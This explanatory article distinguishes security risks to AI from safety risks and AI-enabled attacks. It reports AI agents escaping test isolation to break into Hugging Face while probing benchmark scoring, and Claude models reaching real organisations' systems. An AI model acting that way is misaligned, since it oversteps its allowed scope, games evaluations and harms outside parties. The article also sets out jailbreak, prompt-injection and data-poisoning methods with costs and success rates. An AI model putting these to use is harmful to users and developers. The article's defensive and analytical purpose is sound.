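# Cyber security risks to AI systems, and how they differ from AI safety risks and AI-enabled cyber attacks

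## The three kinds of risk and the parts of an AI system

Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence (AI) are the risks that someone attacks an AI system through its data, its software, its servers or the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. People often discuss them together with two related subjects: the harm an AI system does when nobody has attacked it, and the use of AI to attack other computers. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) separated the three in May 2024, when it consulted the public on security requirements for AI. The consultation paper, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, covered cyber security risks to AI and left out "safety or the cyber security risks that stem from AI", which other parts of government were handling.

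The consultation closed on 9 August 2024 with 123 responses. Of those who answered the question, 80% backed the plan to write a voluntary code and then turn it into an international standard, according to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). But in a survey for DSIT of 350 UK businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no security practices specific to AI, and another 13% were unsure.

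### Three kinds of risk

A security risk to AI is the risk that someone attacks an AI system or its data, weights, software or servers. In May 2023, a security researcher who publishes as Embrace The Red demonstrated such an attack on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. ChatGPT had plugins that could fetch web pages during a conversation, and a malicious page could take control of the session and send the user's conversation history to the attacker. DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), an assessment carried out for the department by Manchester Metropolitan University and the consultancy Grant Thornton, includes this case. Most of the assessment's 23 cases were also demonstrations, and DSIT acknowledged that only a few came from real life. The literature search ended in February 2024, so the list is a poor guide to how often such attacks happen now.

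A safety risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm through error, malfunction or unintended behaviour, without being compromised by an attacker. For example, in 2018 a self-driving car that nobody had attacked struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The trade article *ETSI Unveils First AI Security Standard Blueprint* reports that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has used the crash to illustrate ethical problems, which it treats separately from security. A more common example is hallucination, which ETSI defines as AI-generated content that appears factual but is incorrect or misleading.

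Cyber risk from AI is the risk that someone uses AI to attack other computer systems. The best-known example is the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and labelled the group behind it GTG-1002. It judged with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

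The human operators picked the targets and built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The framework split each attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and the operators posed as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests. This deception was a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Claude then scanned networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

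Anthropic puts the AI's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90%. It inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, and outsiders cannot check the figure because Anthropic holds the records. In its first public summary, Anthropic overstated the speed as "thousands of requests per second", which it corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude also reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

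Other bodies divide the field in much the same way. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) has separate clauses for unintentional factors, types of attack and misuse of AI. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) at Oxford distinguishes the security of AI from AI-enabled threats, and adds a heading for the use of AI in defence. The kinds of risk are not independent, however. DSIT calls cyber security an "essential precondition" for safety. For example, someone who tampers with a car's vision system can cause the same crash as a fault in that system.

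### Attackers, vulnerabilities and three kinds of damage

An attacker is a person or group who tries to make a system do something its owner has not permitted, such as a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or an employee with a grudge. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, or use. It need not be a programming mistake. For example, letting anyone ask a model unlimited questions is a vulnerability, because a competitor could collect the answers and use them to copy the model.

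Security specialists describe the damage in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, and the ChatGPT plugin attack breached it by exposing private conversations.

Something has integrity if nobody has altered it without permission. In July 2023, researchers at the company Mithril Security altered an openly available language model so that it gave false information. They called it PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, where anyone could have downloaded it.

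Availability means that legitimate users can use a system when they need it. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a non-profit body for software security, lists "AI resource exhaustion" among the attacks on running systems. An attacker sends inputs that use so much computing power that the service slows or fails for everyone else.

A single asset can face more than one of these kinds of risk. *Secure AI infrastructure*, a UK government call for information, asks companies how they assess risks to both the confidentiality and the integrity of model weights. Copying the weights breaches their confidentiality but leaves the original model working as before. If an attacker edits the weights, their integrity is lost and every user of the model gets the altered version, even if nothing is stolen.

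### One model from data to agent

An attacker can target other parts of an AI system besides the model. Edward Austin, the lead author of a review of the research for DSIT, said in Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* that the cyber security of AI "goes beyond the models themselves". To follow one model through its life, suppose an online shop wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about products and orders, which is one of the uses ETSI works through in its guidance.

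The first step in building an AI system is collecting data. For a language model, this is mostly text from public web pages, along with licensed material and examples that people have labelled by hand. An attacker who controls one of those pages can plant text in the data (data poisoning), and an attacker who gains access to the labelling work can corrupt the labels. DSIT expects developers to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which came out of the consultation, therefore recommends that they record where each item came from and when they obtained it. Developers can then check later reports of poisoning against these records.

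Training turns the data into a model. A language model starts as a huge set of numbers, called weights, whose values are not yet useful. Training software runs a passage through the model, which predicts the next fragment of text. The software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, then repeats this across the whole collection. RAND, an American research organisation, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode the model's core capabilities. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. During training, attackers can target the training code, the software libraries it uses, the engineers' accounts and the machines. Most of these would be targets in any software company. DSIT requires developers to keep training in dedicated environments and to give each person and program only the access they need.

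A shop is unlikely to train a language model from scratch. It takes an existing model, or pays a supplier for one, and may fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller, chosen collection of data, perhaps past conversations with customers, so that the weights shift towards the new task. Both the new data and the existing model are open to attack at this point. Some of the customers who wrote part of the data may be hostile, and the model may carry a backdoor from an earlier owner. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

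Between training and use, the weights are stored as files, which an attacker can copy or alter. How much a copy matters depends on whether the developer publishes the weights. Developers of closed-weight models keep the files to themselves and sell access through an application programming interface (API), so they lose control of the model if someone steals the files. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Theft is not a concern for these models, but users might download a tampered copy, as they could have done with PoisonGPT. DSIT requires developers who share parts of a model to publish cryptographic hashes with them. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the file.

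Inference is the running of a trained model to produce outputs. A customer types a question, the shop's software adds a system prompt (standing instructions about tone and rules), and the model generates a reply. The weights do not change, and an attacker at this stage needs no access to the files. He can:

- craft an input that makes the model give a wrong output, which ETSI calls an evasion attack;
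- insert instructions that displace the shop's own, which is prompt injection;
- reconstruct the system prompt from the replies;
- send many queries and build an approximate copy of the model from the answers, which is model extraction.

Newcomers can misread the term "inference attack", which DSIT uses only for the recovery of sensitive information about the training data or the users from a model's outputs.

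The shop may then turn its assistant into an agent, an AI system that acts through tools, by connecting the model to the order database, an email account and the refund system. The model produces a command, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. This repeats until the task is finished. Every email the agent reads is now a possible route for an attacker, and the agent's passwords and tools are also targets. Where several agents work together, OWASP adds the risk of forged messages between them. A hostile instruction that would once have produced a strange sentence in a chat window can now cause the agent to pay out money. DSIT applies a long-standing rule from ordinary computer security, that the system should have only the permissions its job requires and that the risk of each should be assessed.

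The shop continues to change the system after deployment by retraining it, patching the software and eventually replacing it. NCSC Ireland (2026), the Irish government's cyber security centre, warns public bodies that new vulnerabilities can emerge at this stage as organisations update models and the models interact with new data. An attacker can take advantage of late patches, or of logs that record too little to show what happened. Old copies of the training data and the model remain worth stealing after the shop has stopped using them. DSIT added a principle on secure disposal after the consultation.

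### How AI differs from other software

DSIT justified a separate code for AI by citing four differences from other software: data poisoning, model obfuscation, indirect prompt injection, and "operational differences associated with data management". In December 2025, ETSI adopted the same four in the standard that grew out of the code, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

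Data poisoning lets an attacker change how a system behaves without touching its program code, by planting material in the model's training data. Model obfuscation most plausibly means that people cannot tell how a model will behave by examining its weights, so they can miss a hidden fault. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email, instead of in the user's message. Data management differs because developers and operators collect, move and reuse data throughout the system's life, and some of that data is confidential while some will change the model.

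The reading of "model obfuscation" given here is a guess, because neither DSIT nor ETSI defines the phrase in its glossary. In ordinary security, "obfuscation" means deliberate disguise, as when criminals scramble malicious code to get it past a virus scanner. Two sources support the reading given here, however. DSIT noted in the draft code that large, complex models are "more difficult to interpret" than simple ones. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, by Trend Micro, which sells security products, describes the same difficulty with backdoors. The malicious part lies in what the model has learned, and traditional detection methods largely fail to find it there.

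The 2024 assessment for DSIT has a more useful test for sorting individual vulnerabilities. It classes a vulnerability as AI if it arises only because AI is present, as software if it would exist without any AI, and as both if it can arise from either. Stealing a model through its outputs falls under AI, missing encryption on a network connection under software, and a badly secured interface under both. The assessment does not always apply the test well. For example, it puts insider threats under AI alone, though dishonest employees are a danger to any organisation.

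They describe unchecked input both as a software flaw, where an attacker types database commands into a web form, and as an AI flaw, where an attacker feeds instructions to a model. In both cases, the system receives a command where its designers expected data. DSIT treats AI security as a subset of cyber security and tells organisations to read its AI code of practice as an addendum to its code of practice for software in general.

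## How to tell which kind of risk an incident shows

An incident is harder to classify than a vulnerability, which an engineer can classify by examining the affected system. Investigators also need to know what caused the incident and whom it harmed, and at first they may not know either. Researchers and governments use two tests. One uses intent to separate accidents from the work of an adversary. The other uses the direction of harm to separate incidents in which the AI system was the target from those in which it was the source. Many incidents get the same classification under both tests, but when the results differ, the choice of test can determine which team responds and what it tries to repair.

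### Accident or adversary

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. AI security is the system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. If an AI misreads an X-ray and gives a wrong diagnosis, that is a safety problem if the cause was a flaw in the image, but a security problem if someone poisoned the AI's training data.

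The distinction matters because a defence against accidents may do nothing against an adversary. Lin and colleagues explain this with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum (here a CRC), a short number computed from the message with a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to whatever arrives, and if noise has changed the message, the numbers will almost certainly differ. But Eve, who alters the message on purpose, can compute a new checksum for her version and attach that instead, so Bob's check won't reveal the change. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code (MAC), which also depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

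*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about probability. Suppose a model fails by accident once in a million uses. A developer with enough data on ordinary use can estimate that rate and may decide to accept it. But an attacker who finds the input that triggers the failure can cause it every time. Safety engineers therefore try to reduce the average loss over the inputs they expect, while security engineers try to reduce the largest loss that any attacker could cause. A filter that catches most accidental failures is a success by the standard of safety, but security researchers will largely dismiss it once someone finds a single attack that gets past it. Qi and colleagues think that critics who dismiss safety training because jailbreaks defeat it are confusing the two standards, since the training does reduce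 accidental harm.

Safety work has traditionally protected the outside world from the system, while security work has protected the system from malicious outsiders. Some funders separate the two. The US National Science Foundation excluded defence against adversaries from its programme on safe learning systems, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded such defences under a separate programme. This division can leave some work undone. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a framework for managing risk in medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue further guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cyber security, and a 2022 law required them to do so.

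Investigators often cannot apply the intent test because they do not know the intent. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs exercises on AI failures. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector that analysts are using to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The bias might come from poorly chosen training data, or someone might have planted it, and the analysts have to decide what to do about the video before they find out. Intent can also be hard to label even when it is known. Qi and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed after users fed it hostile inputs, and note that people often do this out of curiosity or for amusement. It is not obvious that such people are adversaries.

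### Target or source

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its limits during training or testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed them with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) where most people would write AI, regardless of how capable the systems are. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use the new term in official communications.

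The practices deal with what the agencies call an "SI control incident". As The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports the definition, an event has to meet four conditions:

- one or more AI agents take significant actions;
- the actions are "uninstructed";
- they compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit;
- the purpose of those measures is to define the intended scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

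The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its information and are already defined in US law. The two can overlap, for example when an agent breaks into somebody else's network, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' other examples include an agent that makes unauthorised payments, contacts outside parties without permission or moves physical machinery in ways its operator has not allowed. An event that stops short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one is a "near-miss".

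An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also reports. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, because an action directed by an attacker counts as instructed. For example, the online shop's agent can read email and issue refunds. If a fraudster sends an email with a hidden command to refund $500 and the agent pays, this is a prompt injection, and the agent was following the attacker's instruction. The agencies treat a model with a planted backdoor the same way, because whoever planted it chose the behaviour in advance. But if the shop tells the agent to reduce complaints and limits refunds to $50, the agent might find a way around the limit and pay angry customers whatever they ask. Nobody directed it to do that, so if the sums are significant,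 the shop has had a control incident.

Identifying the kind of risk is useful because each kind needs a different repair. After a control incident, the agencies advise operators to pause similar agents and check whether they behaved the same way. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect later. This advice suits a fault the model has learned, because every copy of the model will share it. After a prompt injection, the urgent task is to find the hostile text and block the route it came through.

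An investigator may not be able to tell at first whether an agent was hijacked or went beyond its task unprompted. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article, sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, that makes this point. When an incident begins, the agent's reasons are usually unknown. The investigator has an account, its permissions and a log of what it did, and these look much the same in both cases. BeyondTrust sells tools for managing accounts and permissions, so it has an interest in making them the centre of the investigation, but the point is sound. The agencies' definition works better for classifying an incident afterwards than for deciding what to do in the first hour.

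A co-founder of Mitiga, another security company, complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that leaving prompt injection and backdoors out of the NIST document creates a blind spot. The omission is a larger problem for a company whose agent works on its customers' email than for the developers who are the document's main audience, because they mostly run agents in environments they have built themselves. Such a company needs a plan for attacks on its AI system and for misuse or malfunction. NIST is considering separate guidance for both, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

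A test based on the target can count an incident as a security incident even if nobody attacked the system. For an earlier exercise on AI incidents, CISA used a definition that covered events endangering the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enabled or created, or of the information on them. SecurityWeek reports that an event also had to be serious enough to disrupt the system's behaviour and require intervention. If a technician deleted a model by mistake, that could meet CISA's definition, but the intent test would treat it as a safety incident because it was an accident.

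### Seven cases under both tests

The table applies the tests to seven common kinds of incident. The last column gives the kind of risk under the previous section's definitions, which are based on both intent and target.

| Case | Accident or adversary? | Target or source? | Control incident? | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a wrong medical answer | Accident | Source | No, it only gave a bad answer | Safety risk |
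| A user jailbreaks a chatbot | Usually an adversary | Target, then source if the output does harm | No, the user asked for it | Disputed |
| A web page hijacks an agent by prompt injection | Adversary | Target, then source if the agent harms others | No, the attacker instructed it | Security risk to AI |
| An attacker poisons a model's training data | Adversary | Target, then source when the model misbehaves | No, the attacker chose the behaviour | Security risk to AI |
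| A thief steals model weights | Adversary | Target | No | Security risk to AI |
| A criminal uses a chatbot to write malware | Adversary | Source | No, the criminal instructed it | Cyber risk from AI |
| An agent breaks into another company unasked | Accident, as no person intended it | Source, with the other company as target | Yes | Safety risk that becomes a cyber attack |

The wrong medical answer and the stolen weights are easy to classify by asking whether the AI system is the target or the source of harm. Prompt injection and poisoning are harder because the system is first the victim and then the means by which other people are harmed. Qi and colleagues describe a chain in which an adversary compromises some property of the system, the system behaves abnormally, and the people around it may suffer. The chain starts with a security failure and ends with a safety problem. An investigator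 who looks only at the end may try to retrain the misbehaving model when the problem is a contaminated dataset or a hostile web page.

The tests disagree about a criminal who uses a chatbot to write malware. Lin and colleagues list the intentional misuse of chatbots to produce malicious code under security, because the user means harm. But if the chatbot answers without a jailbreak, nobody has attacked it. Its data is still confidential, its weights are unaltered, and other customers can still use it. Better protection against intruders would not have helped. The target-or-source test sorts this incident better, because the intent test groups it with stolen weights even though the victims and remedies are different.

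No human adversary was behind the agent that broke into another company, so under the intent test the break-in counts as a safety failure, like the wrong medical answer. That classification is reasonable for the agent's operator, who has to find out why the agent left its task, but it is little help to the company that was broken into, which needs to respond as it would to any other intruder in its network.

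Neither intent nor the direction of harm is enough on its own to tell the three kinds of risk apart. Intent separates safety from security, but it doesn't separate an attack on an AI system from an attack that uses one. The direction of harm separates those two, but it groups a malfunction with malware that a criminal made using AI, because in both cases the harm comes from the AI system. So an investigator needs to ask whether anyone attacked the AI system, whether the system harmed anyone else, and who, if anyone, directed it to. Some incidents will involve more than one kind of risk, and it is better to record all of them than to pick one.

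### The dispute over jailbreaks

A jailbreak is the hardest of the seven to classify, because the attacker is also a customer. The attacker uses a legitimate account and the developer's own interface, and may be the only person who sees the result.

From a security point of view, a jailbreak is a failure whether or not the model's answer is dangerous, because the guardrail, meaning whatever makes the model refuse, is itself a part of the system that needs protecting. Qi and colleagues reported this argument in 2024 as a reply to critics of jailbreak research. The critics often took the example of asking a model how to build a bomb, and said that the answers were inappropriate but too naive and impractical to help anyone, so the jailbreak was not a real hazard. On the security view, researchers can use such cases to study attacks on guardrails and defences against them before more capable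 models make the same failures dangerous.

The critics' argument has weakened since then. The operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign jailbroke Claude and used it to break into real organisations, so those results were practical. But the critics' broader point still holds, because most jailbreaks are not like this one, and the harm from a jailbreak depends on what the model can do and what the user could have done without it.

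Google has used a similar argument to decide what to pay for in its bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders who report security flaws. Its rules for AI products excluded potentially harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer to a harmful question when the answer was already online (Google, 2023). By October 2025 it had replaced this arrangement with a dedicated AI programme, which excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Google said that it "cares deeply" about these problems but that a bounty was the wrong way to handle faults in content (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*), and it asked people to report them through the product's feedback function instead.

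The exclusion was narrower than it sounds. SQ Magazine's list of what the programme covered in October 2025 includes prompt injections embedded in web content, making an AI system unlock someone's smart home devices, and getting Gemini, Google's model, to summarise a user's private emails and send them to an attacker. Google was probably sorting reports by their consequences, which would reconcile the two accounts. A report is about content if the prompt only makes the model produce text it should have refused, but Google pays for it as a security flaw if the same technique moves another person's data or operates that person's devices.

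The scope of a bug bounty is a weak guide to what counts as security, because it also reflects what a company has the resources to review and repair. Engineers can usually fix a leak of private email once and check that the fix works. A jailbreak may work again as soon as someone rewords it, so a company that paid for every wording would keep receiving new claims. Google stopped requiring a single label for each report it accepted. It put abuse and security into one reward table, and a single panel pays the higher of the two rewards.

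Whether an incident is labelled a safety failure or a security failure may still matter in court. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a company releases a model with no guardrails, and a US court could find it liable if the model causes harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards, the court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The law is unsettled, partly because the industry has no agreed standard for resisting jailbreaks. A developer may therefore prefer to describe a jailbreak as an attack, while someone harmed by the output may prefer to describe it as a product defect.

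It seems most accurate to treat a jailbreak as a security failure of the guardrail, and to judge separately how much harm it allowed. A user who jailbreaks a model out of curiosity is not the operator, and he is not clearly an "adversarial source" either, so the agencies' definition of "uninstructed" does not plainly cover what the model does at his request.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet, but they reached it and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure while trying to complete a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), according to OpenAI's disclosure in The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models,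 investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. Lebanon24, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that they were looking for solutions to problems they had failed to solve, and that OpenAI's researchers blamed training that had rewarded such behaviour. On either account, no person told the agents to attack.

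At OpenAI, this was a control incident, a term the agencies published three months later. The agents broke into another company, a significant action that neither OpenAI nor an outside attacker had directed, and in doing so they defeated the isolation that defined the scope of the test. It was also a safety failure under the intent test, because there was no adversary. OpenAI therefore had to look for the cause in how it trained its models and designed its tests.

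For Hugging Face, the incident was an ordinary security breach. An intruder had got into its systems, and staff had to shut it out and find out what it had touched. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For at least those four days, Hugging Face knew it was a target but could not reliably apply the intent test, because the evidence about intent was in OpenAI's logs. A sensible defender would have assumed a human attacker, and most of the emergency work would have been the same. The risk specific to AI came from the models Hugging Face stores. An intruder who can alter files in a model library could pass tampered models to everyone who downloads them, so staff would have to check the models as well as the servers.

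It was also an AI-run cyber attack, and it needed less human involvement than the GTG-1002 campaign, in which people chose the victims. Nobody chose Hugging Face as a target. A company that expects AI cyber attacks only from criminals and spies would not have planned for this attacker.

The October practices deal mostly with OpenAI's side of such an event. The co-founder of Mitiga objects that they are written for organisations that train or test agents, whereas none of the organisations affected by this year's incidents was doing either when it was hit. By his count, four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. He puts the true number at more than 80, but that is his own tally, and his company sells incident response. His criticism is partly unfair,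 because the agencies do ask operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems were used only to reach another target. But notice can come late, as when OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia about a breach there, according to the same article.

Three cases at Anthropic are harder to classify. The Space Lab reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. The operator had instructed the models to break into practice targets, as part of capture-the-flag exercises, but not into those organisations' systems. TechRadar adds that the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. The agencies' definition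 includes implicit limits, and one of their examples is an agent that exploits a weakness introduced by human error, which suggests that these cases count as control incidents. However, the models had been given false information about where the limits were, so correcting the network connection and the instructions would do more to prevent a repeat than retraining the model would.

### How one kind of risk leads to another

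A security failure can cause a safety failure, as when someone tampers with a car's vision system. Lin and colleagues also describe safety failures that cause security failures. A model that accepts its inputs too readily has a safety flaw even when nobody is exploiting it, and the same flaw makes prompt injection easier. Fixing one kind of risk can also increase the other. Making a model more transparent helps engineers find faults, but it may also show attackers where the model is weak. Training a model to resist hostile inputs can reduce its accuracy on ordinary ones.

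The theft of a model's weights is a security failure that also creates cyber risk from AI. Many of a developer's safeguards are outside the weights, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs and staff who watch for suspicious accounts. Anthropic could detect the GTG-1002 campaign because the group's requests passed through its service. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where none of these safeguards apply and the developer cannot shut it down. The thief can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

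As AI systems get better at breaking into networks, the companies that build them also face more capable attackers, and their model weights are an attractive target. A thief could use the stolen model to attack another developer. The attack may also come from an AI agent inside the company. The October practices advise operators to design their controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, and to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights. If an agent copied the weights to an outside server without being asked, the developer would have both a control incident and a loss of weights, even though no human had stolen them.

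## Poisoning of training data

An attacker can poison a model's training data without breaking into the developer's computers. He puts text or images where the developer will collect them and hopes that some will get past the filters. During training, the model learns to link a trigger, such as an unusual string of characters, to a behaviour the attacker has chosen. After the developer releases the model, the attacker supplies the trigger and gets the behaviour.

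The attack can fail at any of these steps. For years, researchers studied mainly the training step and assumed that the poisoned data was already in the training set. Since 2023 they have also measured how much poisoned data gets into training sets, how much the attack needs to work, and whether its effect survives later training.

### Damage, backdoors and biased opinions

Some poisoning makes a model worse in general. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of label flipping, in which an attacker swaps the correct labels on training examples so that the model makes more mistakes. A developer has a fair chance of noticing this, because the model does badly on ordinary tests. Those tests miss a backdoor unless they happen to contain its trigger, which can be a word, a sentence, a pattern in an image or even a style of writing. *A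 Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) added different shares of gibberish to the training data of language models and measured the effect on clean text. This is a sensible way to measure general damage, but it would miss a backdoor.

An attacker may also want to change a model's opinions, which requires no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Anyone who asks such a model to compare the two companies could get a slanted answer.

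Different people can reach the data at each stage of training. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, uses mostly public web text, so anyone who can publish a web page can try to poison it. To reach fine-tuning data, an attacker would have to become one of the contractors who write the examples or, in the case of the online shop, one of its customers. Developers also train models on feedback, in which people pick the better of two answers. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier attacks on feedback data that planted a universal jailbreak, a trigger that makes the model comply with any harmful request.

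### Getting poison into the data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that an attacker could cheaply poison popular image datasets by buying expired domain names. These datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, because the images took up too much space or raised copyright and privacy problems. Everyone who used a list had to download the images again, sometimes years later. By then some domain names had expired, and anyone could buy them and put different images at the same addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, roughly 40,000 or 70,000 images respectively. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of each of the ten datasets the researchers examined.

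Earlier attacks had often needed to control only 0.01% of the data, so these shares were large enough to worry about. In those attacks, however, the attacker could also change the captions, while someone who buys an expired domain controls only the images.

Carlini and colleagues also found a way to poison copies of Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a known schedule and copies its articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will copy a given page. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit made just before Wikipedia copies the page stays in the snapshot.

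The weakness behind the $60 attack has mostly been fixed. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted a check that compares the hash of each downloaded image with the hash of the original. The weakness was also an ordinary one, since criminals were already buying expired domains to exploit the trust that people and software still placed in them, and hash checks are a standard defence.

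Text for language models is harder to protect, because developers collect web pages and have no trusted earlier versions to compare them with. Graf and colleagues tested whether an attacker could poison this text by leaving comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming live sites, they took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in open training datasets, and replaced the comments with poisoned ones. They then ran the pages through the software that developers use to prepare training data.

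Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. On those pages, 71.9% of the poisoned comments were still there after the software had stripped out menus and other clutter. Only 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset, which remove pages that are badly formed, not in English or of low quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a page from the archive carries a poisoned comment into the training data:

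0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

This is about twice the share of Dolma 3's documents that come from Wikipedia (0.067%). An attacker who tried pages at random would need to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset. Most of those attempts would fail only because the page had no comments, so an attacker who skipped such pages would need to try only about 6,300, which is easy with automated software. The real number is probably higher, since some sites block automated comments in ways that cannot be seen in an archived page, and the attacker cannot be sure which pages a crawler (a program that collects web pages) will visit. Commercial developers may also use stricter filters than Dolma 3's.

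Some opponents of AI already use tools that feed poisoned text to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of these tools. Poison Fountain generates plausible documentation and program code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes, a tarpit, traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages to waste their time. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that ran such tools. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and the tools' own developers ran all three sites, so this is not evidence of wide use. One Nepenthes page from 2025 had also reached FineWeb, an open training dataset. It contained the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter scored the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

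The filters did little to separate Poison Fountain's errors from real material. Annotators checked 322 of its documents and found at least one fault in 68%, such as an invented fact or a programming function that does not exist. Even so, 93.6% of its code passed the filters behind StarCoder2, an open model for programming, compared with 95% of real code from the public site GitHub. For text, the share that passed ranged from 0.1% to 50.8%, depending on which dataset's filters Zhang and colleagues used. When the filters removed a page, it was usually because of its format. In one test with nonsense text, leaving out the full stop at the end of each paragraph cut the share that passed FineWeb's filters from 91.9% to 16.4%.

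Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on this material, so its effect is unknown. Developers of programming models would also be unlikely to collect the code unless it got into public repositories.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier experiments on poisoning pre-training data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. If that share amounted to hundreds of thousands of documents, a few hundred would have little effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using what they describe as the largest pre-training poisoning experiments to date. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

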